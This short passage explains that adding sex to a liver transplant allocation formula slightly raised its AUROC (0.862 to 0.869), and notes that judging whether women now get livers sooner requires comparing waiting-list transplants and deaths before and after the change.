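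In the developers' tests, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.862 to 0.869, so adding sex to the formula reduced a known bias without making the score less accurate. Removing race from the kidney formula, by contrast, helped Black patients. The AUROC doesn't measure whether women now get livers sooner. To find out, the network has to compare transplants and deaths among women and men on the waiting list before and after the change.
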